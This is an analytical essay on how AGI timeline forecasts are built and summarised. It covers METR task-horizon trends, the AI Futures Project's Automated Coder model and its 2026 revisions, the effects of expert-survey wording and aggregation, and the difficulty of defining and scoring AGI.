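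At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of 41 minutes on software tasks. A year later, the best model METR had tested reached 2 hours 53 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). That is a fourfold increase, or a doubling about every six months.

To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to choose a target horizon, a required success rate and a doubling time. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks at the required rate, the target is three working years (about 6,000 hours), and the horizon doubles every 5.5 months. Reaching the target then takes 12.6 doublings, or five years and nine months. If the target is one working year and the doubling time is four months, it takes three years and eight months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made both changes to his assumptions in early 2026. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes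 the shorter doubling time to new METR data, and the lower target to his judgement of how impressive one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was.

The required success rate matters at least as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of more like hours or days. If the horizons differ by a factor of 500, they are about nine doublings apart, or about three years of progress at four months per doubling.

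People also disagree about whether the doubling time will stay constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the one-year target arrives after 27 months instead of 44. Any number of doublings takes less than 40 months in total, so every target, however long, is less than 40 months away. This curve is hard to distinguish from steady doubling with only a few years of data, but the two give very different dates.

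In May 2025, Second Thoughts objected to reading METR's trend as "AGI in five years". The trend covers tasks that an expert could do and that METR could time and score, and most of them were in software. It is evidence about when AI will be able to do long programming tasks. To get an AGI date from it, a forecaster also needs a view on how the rest of cognitive work relates to those tasks.

### The AI Futures Model

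The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is a threshold model in which AI speeds up the growth of its own inputs. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up using AI for coding. This is narrower than AGI and should come earlier. As the AI Futures Project described the model in August 2026, it works roughly like this:

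1. It projects effective compute from trends in computing and in the number of human researchers.
2. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.
3. As AI takes over more of the coding and research, algorithms improve faster and effective compute grows faster.
4. It runs many simulations, each with different values for the uncertain quantities, drawn from ranges that a forecaster has chosen. The share of simulations in which the milestone has arrived by a given year is the cumulative probability.
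5. The forecaster adjusts the resulting curve by hand for whatever the model leaves out.

At first, the group used METR's time horizon for the second step. It projected the horizon as effective compute grew, and took the requirement to be the level of effective compute at which the horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder. By August 2026 it saw "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows how long the horizon must be, or whether any finite horizon is long enough. The group therefore added two other ways to estimate the requirement and combined all three in a weighted mixture.

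One of these methods uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on a general index of AI ability, and the forecasters guess what revenue a company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder. The other, which the group trusts most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

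Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32 moves the date only to September 2028, because the increase takes less than one more doubling. Changing today's uplift has a much larger effect. METR had measured 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030.

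One reader asked why any speed-up of human programmers should lead to a company that can do without them. A programmer who works 20 times faster is still needed, and an AI that multiplies human effort produces nothing when that effort is zero. The full model partly addresses this by simulating how the share of coding tasks that AI can do alone rises to 100%. The simple version just assumes a level of uplift at which people are no longer needed.

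Kokotajlo found it striking that the three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement among three separate measurements would, because the same person chose the inputs for each method and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The group acknowledged that its members might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Eli Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs.

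The group also uses a check much like Hanson's calculation, comparing real progress with the schedule in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might develop, with full automation of coding at the start of 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. The scenario allowed 1.75 years from its publication in April 2025 to the Automated Coder. At 75% of the pace, this takes 2.33 years and ends in mid-2027. At 60%, it ends in early 2028. The method assumes that the ratio stays constant, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and research staff to slow, which would lower the ratio unless automated research made up the difference.

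### Three forecasts from one model

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives final forecasts for the Automated Coder from three people who used the same model with their own inputs and adjustments. All the forecasts use the group's assumption of the fastest feasible progress. The last column scales up the time from mid-August 2026 to each person's 10% date by simple proportion.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% | Simple proportion: 50% and 90% |
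|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | September 2028 and May 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | September 2028 and May 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | October 2030 and February 2034 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead give the same month for a 10% probability, so simple proportion gives them the same later dates, but their actual 90% dates are almost 20 years apart. Simple proportion is off by only a month for Kokotajlo's 90% date. For Lifland, it is off by nine months at the median but gives a 90% date more than 36 years too early.

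Lifland's forecast follows the "soon or much later" pattern, taking two and a half years to rise from 10% to 50% and nearly 41 more to reach 90%. In a discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project explained that computing and human research labor are projected to grow more slowly in later years, so the probability that does not fall in the early years is spread over many later ones. It added that new evidence of delay may therefore make a forecaster less certain of the date.

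Forecasters' manual adjustments also lengthen the tail. Halstead's model runs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and doesn't treat training data as a separate constraint. He had made a similar correction to the group's previous model, moving its date for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and he believed that later events had supported the change.

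The AI Futures Project named a few differences in inputs to explain why Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder sooner than Lifland does. Among considerations outside the model, the biggest difference was probably intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents leads to full automation in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

### How the dates moved in 2026

Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029 when the model came out, mid-2028 in the spring update and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. Both medians moved about two years earlier over about eight months.

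A bigger revision came on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's internal index of AI ability had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

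Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The group now focused on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Lifland's median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. Members' estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2027, using the group's top-expert standard, ranged from 35% to 65%.

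The group based its forecast partly on simple extrapolations. A straight line through AI's recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how the group handles uncertainty about the inputs. An exponential curve fitted to employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work reaches it in mid-2028. The group also reran its full model and kept only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date in these was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May made the dates later, because those simulations had slower growth.

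Discarding simulations that don't match events is a sound way to learn from data if the model is right. But a result that the model gave less than a 4% chance is also evidence that the model is wrong. If it is wrong, the few remaining simulations may match events for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw and reached no firm conclusion.

Outsiders accepted the direction of the revision more readily than its size. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He thought much of the change came from forecasters catching up with what the companies had already been saying about their own pace. Noahpinion pointed out that METR had relied on Anthropic's internal index and on unpublished data, so readers have to guess how far to trust the result. The 1.9 figure also comes from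 one company over one year. If the true figure is 1.5, the lower end of METR's interval, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's own contribution is a factor of 1.4 rather than 1.7.

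## How survey wording and summaries move the date

Much of the disagreement among forecasters who build models comes from their choice of inputs. Researchers who survey experts instead must still decide whether to ask for a probability or a year, how to describe the milestone and how to combine the answers. Each of these decisions can move the date by decades.

### Asking for a probability or for a year

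In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They worded every question about timing in two ways and gave each respondent one wording at random. One of the questions was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-years wording asked half the respondents for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The fixed-probabilities wording asked the other half how many years it would take for that chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

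The chance of HLMI reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years group and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group. The two curves should have nearly coincided, because respondents in both groups gave three points on the same cumulative curve, and two large random groups should hold much the same opinions.

The gap already appears in the raw answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answer to each question, including those about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be fully automated.

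| Milestone | Question type | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed-years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| HLMI | Fixed-probabilities | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 |
| FAOL | Fixed-years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |
| FAOL | Fixed-probabilities | 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70, 90% within 100 |

Half the respondents in the fixed-probabilities group thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 20 years. If the fixed-years group had held the same views, its median probability for 20 years would have been at least 50%, but it was 30%. The fixed-years answers didn't reach 50% until 40 years, at least 20 years later than the answers from the other group, although both groups came from the same profession.

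The effect also appears for nearer milestones. The median respondent to fixed-years questions gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. With fixed-probabilities questions, about 85% of respondents expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner. Some respondents also had trouble with cumulative probability. Across the whole survey, 196 people gave chances that fell for later years, which is impossible, and the researchers removed those answers.

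AI Impacts (2017), the research group behind the surveys, calls this pattern chance-date bias. People forecast an event later when asked for its chance of happening by a given date than when asked for the date by which it has a given chance of happening. The group had seen the bias in its 2016 survey of AI researchers and among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It called the evidence modest and had not come across the bias elsewhere. The same difference appeared in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

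Anchoring, the habit of starting from a convenient number and adjusting it too little, is a plausible explanation. Here the starting point is the present, when the wait and the chance are both zero. Someone asked for a year would therefore name one that is too early, and someone asked for a probability would name one that is too low, which matches the direction of the gap in the surveys. The wording of the questions may also influence the answers. Asking for the year of a 90% chance suggests that there is such a year, while a fixed-years question leaves the respondent free to stay at 50% forever. The AI surveys offer little direct support for either explanation, because they have measured the bias but not its cause.

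Hints of this kind can change answers a great deal. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave examples of the odds of rare events. The chance of AGI isn't tiny, so the effect on it is probably much smaller, but a factor of two in the waiting time is still a large difference.

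Nobody knows which question type gives better forecasts, and the researchers gave the two equal weight. Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI experts have recently expected too little progress. This slightly favors the earlier dates, although a question type that always produced early dates would look accurate in any period of fast progress. In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

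### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues needed a complete curve for each person in order to combine people who had named probabilities with people who had named years, so they fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can go exactly through two of a respondent's points but usually not through all three. The researchers chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability.

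This method gives an error of five percentage points the same weight everywhere on the curve. But moving a respondent from 50% to 55% barely changes their forecast, while moving them from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of a longer wait from 6% to 1%. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. He judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of respondents. But the combined forecast hardly changed when he used curves that pass through all three points.

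The next step, combining the answers, matters more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. (Replies of "never" would have distorted a mean of the years. The researchers had entered them as 100 million years, so the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, against a median of 50.) Suppose three people give a milestone chances of 1%, 4% and 70% by 2040. The mean is 25% and the median is 4%. By 2150 the same people might give 30%, 99% and 100%, with a mean of 76% and a median of 99%. When people disagree this much, the mean starts rising early and takes a very long time to approach 100%, while the median rises more steeply.

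The real answers about FAOL look much like this. In Adamczewski's analysis, a large majority of respondents give FAOL a very low chance by 2040 or 2060, and a minority give it a high chance. For 2080 and 2100, respondents cluster near 0% and near 100%.

With the mean, HLMI has a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. FAOL has a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

### Where simple proportion happens to work

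Scaled up from the end of 2023, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 becomes 50% in 2043, only four years before the survey's own median date. For FAOL, simple proportion gives 2093, which is 23 years too early. The table adds the years for 20% and 80%, which come from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method. (His rerun put the FAOL median at 2110 instead of 2116.)

| Chance | HLMI, survey | HLMI, simple proportion | FAOL, survey | FAOL, simple proportion |
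|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2027 | 2037 | 2037 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2031 | 2051 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2043 | 2116 | 2093 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2055 | 2843 | 2135 |

Simple proportion is exactly right at 20% for both milestones. It is also close at the median for HLMI in the earlier surveys, giving the right year for 2016 and missing by three years for 2022. It would be unfair to call the 2023 match a fluke, because the survey's averaged curves rise in nearly a straight line for a while.

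But the curves then bend, and the 10% figure doesn't show where. At 80%, simple proportion gives a date 55 years too early for HLMI and about 700 years too early for FAOL. A close match at the median also doesn't show that simple proportion is the right rule, because a constant hazard matches the 2023 medians slightly better, giving 2050 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

The straight stretch of the curve is also a product of averaging. Respondents who were asked fixed-probabilities questions gave median answers of 40 years for a 10% chance of FAOL and 70 years for 50%. Simple proportion would give 200 years for 50%. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues reported medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for 10%, 50% and 90%, where simple proportion would give 250 years for 50% and 450 for 90%. Typical respondents therefore expect the chance of FAOL to stay low for decades and then rise quickly. The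 averaged curve reaches 10% after 14 years because a minority expects FAOL much sooner, and it takes centuries to reach 80% because another minority expects it very late or never. The slope between those points mostly reflects disagreement among respondents.

### Tasks and occupations

The 69-year gap between the medians for HLMI and FAOL is hard to explain because the two milestones are so similar. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so a consistent forecaster should expect FAOL no later than HLMI. Respondents to earlier and later surveys also expected FAOL decades after HLMI.

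| Survey | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from the newest survey in the series, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the researchers collected the answers in December 2024, well over a year before publication. The survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because it samples from conferences where those companies now publish less. The median date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier over eight years, but the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" still moves it by almost three times as much.

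In the 2023 figures, asking about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) lengthened the wait by a similar factor at both probabilities. The wait for a 10% chance was four years for HLMI and 14 years for FAOL, or 3.5 times as long. The wait for a 50% chance was 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL, or about 3.9 times as long.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so someone who expects a war or a ban could give FAOL a later date without contradiction. But this can explain only part of the gap. HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047, while FAOL doesn't reach 20% until 2051. For disruption alone to explain that, respondents would have to believe that it will delay or prevent full automation in at least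 60% of the futures in which machines would otherwise be capable of it by 2047.

Some respondents may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or assumed that automating an occupation meant employers must actually replace their workers, although both questions told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. There is a little evidence against the explanation about physical work. Before the FAOL question, respondents were asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. If physical work had been their main concern, more of them would probably have named building trades.

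That request may be part of the cause. Before they gave a date for FAOL, respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of an especially difficult job. People asked about HLMI had done none of this. People can easily say that machines will do "every task" in 20 years if they haven't pictured any particular task, but this is harder after thinking about specific jobs. If this is what happened, the later dates might be the more considered ones. But dwelling on the hardest job could equally make people too pessimistic about automating all the others.

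*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds none of the possible explanations fully satisfactory, though several could combine. It also notes that the FAOL date varies more between surveys than the HLMI date. A future survey could separate the causes by asking some respondents about FAOL without the earlier questions about particular jobs, and others about HLMI without the sentence on disruption.

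### One date from both milestones

Most people who cite the 2023 survey never mention FAOL. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited it and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He thought that publishing two results made it easier for readers to pick whichever suited them, and that researchers should offer a single headline figure.

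His own version gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight, fits a curve through all three of each respondent's points, and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the one people usually quote, but the 80% date is slightly earlier. The survey answers were the same, and the shift comes almost entirely from adding FAOL and using the median, since the new curves made little difference.

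Simple proportion now gives dates that are too late. Counting from the end of 2023, scaling up a 20% chance by 2048 gives 50% by 2086 and 80% by 2123, which are 13 and 20 years too late. With the original averages, simple proportion put the 80% date for HLMI 55 years too early. The direction of the error therefore depends on the method used to combine the answers.

The combined figure is open to doubt. If HLMI and FAOL are different events, a curve that mixes them gives the date of neither. If they are the same event, the respondents contradicted themselves, and the midpoint between their answers may not be a good forecast. Adamczewski replies that everyone already accepts this kind of mixture, because the published HLMI date combines fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers that disagree by a factor of two. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose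 it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years.

He is much more confident that researchers should show how widely the experts disagree. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. A summary such as "Experts say 2073" leaves out both ranges.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Scaling a number in proportion to time makes sense only if the number is a probability. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 to its expert panel, LEAP. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario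 a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, pointed out that the question was what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for events. The panelists' answers were therefore forecasts of a vote, not probabilities of the scenarios. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win, but a reader couldn't work out the 90% from the 55% alone.

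Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 23% chance that AI progress will be so clearly fast that everyone votes for "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 23%, and so is the probability that it wins. Another panelist is sure that in 2030, 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" and most of the rest for "moderate". This panelist also answers 23%, but sees almost no chance that "rapid" will win. Split votes are quite likely. A co-author of the report said in the discussion that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while the post's author considered that scenario close to AGI.

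The report's author defended the question because asking about the panel's later verdict gives vague scenarios a definite outcome, so the institute can reward accurate forecasters. The author also defended calling the results probabilities, as long as the report added that they referred to the "best matching" scenario. The critics continued to object, and in early December 2025 the institute reworded the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

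A reader of the original version who scaled up "23% by the end of 2030" would have concluded that rapid progress had an even chance by late 2036 and was certain by late 2047. Replacing the straight line with a better curve would correct only one of the two errors in those dates. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the other, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

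The correction did not address the forum post's second complaint, that none of the scenarios described a future in which AI barely improves. The critic feared that using "slow" for a scenario with such capable AI would push all the answers upwards. The report's author replied that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that other questions in the survey cover a wider range. A panelist who expects stagnation can choose "slow", but the choice of scenarios may still influence what panelists regard as normal. Measuring that influence would require giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question.

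### One number for a whole forecast

Most readers hear only one number from a forecast, even when the forecaster has drawn a complete curve. In 2026 Toby Ord discussed Daniel Kokotajlo's curve for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (The curve predates the large revision of November 2026.) The most likely single year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050.

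Ord also divided the curve by US presidential terms, which gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

Simple proportion also comes reasonably close to the median here. Starting from 27% by the end of 2028, it reaches 50% in 2031, a year after Kokotajlo's median. It reaches 90% in about 2035, but his curve doesn't reach 90% until after 2050.

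Kokotajlo is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. His median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published when the scenario came out in April 2025. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had later medians, and Scott Alexander, one of them, suggested reading the scenario as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like".

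The authors had explained the title, but the title reached more people than the explanation did. A month-by-month story also has to put each event in some month, and it sounds like a prediction however often its authors mention their uncertainty. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with another of the authors, explains that the scenario was written this way because few good scenarios played events all the way through. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame for the confusion that followed. It noted that it had stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario and had now added a paragraph about this to the foreword, but admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Newspapers had also wrongly attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on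 the group's website, which came from Lifland's settings. The group changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

A co-author later defended building a scenario around the most likely year, as long as that year isn't at an extreme of the forecast and the authors disclose the choice. That is reasonable for a story, but the most likely year summarizes a forecast poorly, as Kokotajlo's 27% by 2028 shows.

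The median is better, but it doesn't show the spread. Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean something like three to five. On Kokotajlo's curve, the years 2029 to 2031 fall within the next presidential term, so they hold at most about 35% of the probability. Ord adds that people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

Two points on the curve are harder to misread than one. Adamczewski recommends describing his version of the 2023 survey as unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Kokotajlo's curve can be summarized the same way using presidential terms, as 28% by January 2029 and 76% by January 2037. A reader who had only the 28% and scaled it up in proportion would expect to reach 76% about three years too soon. A reader with both figures doesn't have to guess how fast the chance rises between them, but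 still can't tell how it changes after 2037.

An 80% interval shows the spread most plainly. A minister who reads "between 2027 and some time after 2050" can see at once that nobody can name the year. But people may mistake the ends for limits, when the forecaster has put a one-in-ten chance beyond each of them. In Kokotajlo's case, the late end isn't even a definite year. An interval also doesn't show which part of it is more likely, so it should come with the median.

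*AI Risk timelines* (2026), a forum post, argues that the headline date should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. According to the post, if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, governments would not plan around the year in which the chance reached 50%. This is a good argument for anyone who believes that AGI could be catastrophic and that preparations have to be finished before it arrives. Safety measures should be timed to an early percentile, just as dams are built to withstand rare floods.

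The 10% year is a weak general summary of a forecast. Readers can infer almost nothing about the rest of the curve from it, as Kokotajlo's and Brendan Halstead's forecasts for the Automated Coder showed. It also depends heavily on method. For HLMI in the 2023 survey, it was 2027 on the averaged curve, but 2028 or 2033 by the median answers, depending on the type of question. Even if the forecast is sound, there is a 90% chance that the headline year will pass without AGI. Critics of the post doubted its 10% chance for 2026, and one put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 far below 1 in 10,000.

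Many decisions don't require a date. Someone deciding whether to start a project can use the probability that AGI arrives before the project has its effect. Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time. Even if its arrival made the book worthless, the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He can calculate this from the 20% alone, without knowing the probability for later years.

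## Forecasting a milestone that has no agreed test

Engineers can check a prediction that 30% of fuel pumps will fail within five years by watching thousands of pumps, and nobody argues about whether a particular pump has failed. Forecasters of AGI have no such set of cases to check their predictions against, and no agreed test for whether AGI has arrived.

A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days can check whether it rained on about twenty of them. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance within five years cannot run the same check, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once and either outcome is compatible with 20%. Sarma and colleagues point out that even experts therefore have no track record on AGI. A good record on short-term questions could be a poor substitute, because the skill may not carry over. In a tournament on existential risk, superforecasters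 and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report*, and the 2026 edition ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee notes that this prediction does not define AGI. Benaich otherwise grades strictly, and marked last year's ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but that rule can't be applied to a prediction that states none.

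### One curve from three definitions

Disagreement about the meaning of AGI widens the distribution of dates. Suppose a forecaster's median dates for a loose, a middle and a strict version of AGI are 2027, 2031 and 2045. Someone asks when AGI will arrive without saying which version they mean. If the forecaster considers each version equally likely, the answer is the average of the three probability distributions.

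| By the end of | Loose | Middle | Strict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 5% | 0% | 18% |
| 2029 | 90% | 25% | 2% | 39% |
| 2031 | 97% | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 2035 | 100% | 90% | 10% | 67% |
| 2045 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| 2055 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 97% |

The average has the same median as the middle version, 2031, but its 80% interval runs from 2027 to about 2050, compared with 2028 to 2035 for the middle version. The average's interval is wider than that of any of the three versions.

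Statisticians split the variance of such a mixture into two parts:

Var(T) = average variance within the definitions + variance between their means.

Research on AI can shrink only the first part. If the forecaster learned that the three versions would arrive in 2027, 2031 and 2045, the first part would be zero, but the answer would still have a standard deviation of nearly eight years. Asking which version is meant removes the second part without any new evidence about AI.

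The median also depends on the weights. If the forecaster gives the strict version half the weight and the others a quarter each, the median moves from 2031 to 2035, even though the forecaster's opinions about technology have not changed.

Simple proportion works badly on such a curve. Scaling up the 18% for 2027 makes AGI certain by mid-2032, but the average is only just above 50% by then. The scaled figure is too high because almost all of that 18% comes from the loose version, which adds little probability after 2029.

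### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters disagree partly about which stage of the process counts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. In the first, an AI with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, people use it widely in products and at work. In the third, it begins to have large measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage, and economists the last. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

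The three stages can reconcile 2030 with 2045 only if the last comes some 15 years after the first. A long delay has a precedent, since American factories became more productive only two to four decades after they began to adopt electricity. But software spreads much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself. Dividing the milestone into stages allows for a 15-year gap but is no evidence that there will be one.

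In November 2026, Zvi listed other events that people mean when they discuss timelines, including humans dropping out of AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and everyone dying. A policy adviser would want to know which of these a date refers to. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in 2024 war games recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

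Two forecasts from the same person can also be about different events. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, debated Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

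The probabilities of 20% by the end of 2028 and 50% by 2040 are for different events. The 20% is for a particular route, in which AI improves AI research so quickly, with a roughly fixed stock of computers, that ten years of progress might take six months. Full automation could also arrive gradually, without that acceleration. Someone who treated the two probabilities as points on one curve would find a hazard of about 11% a year until the end of 2028 and 4% a year afterwards, and would wrongly conclude that Erdil expects progress towards AGI to become much less likely after 2028.

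Erdil's two figures, a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2040, constrain each other. If an early explosion were certain to bring full automation by 2040, it would account for 20 of the 50 percentage points. The other 30 would have to come from the 80% of futures without an early explosion, so full automation by 2040 would have a 37.5% chance in those. If an early explosion led to full automation by 2040 only half the time, that chance would be 50%. Getting from one figure to the other requires a judgement about how often an early explosion would lead to full automation by 2040.

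Some disagreements, however, are about more than wording. Kokotajlo put the chance of the same explosion above 50%. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people who have similar training, work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Written criteria

A forecasting site cannot score a question until somebody writes down what would settle it. Two Metaculus questions do this for AGI with lists of tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) sets the easier target. An early version of its tests appears in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The harder target is a "general" AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a play-money market, uses the same criteria as the Metaculus question.

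| Test | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Average at least 90% on an exam covering dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each |
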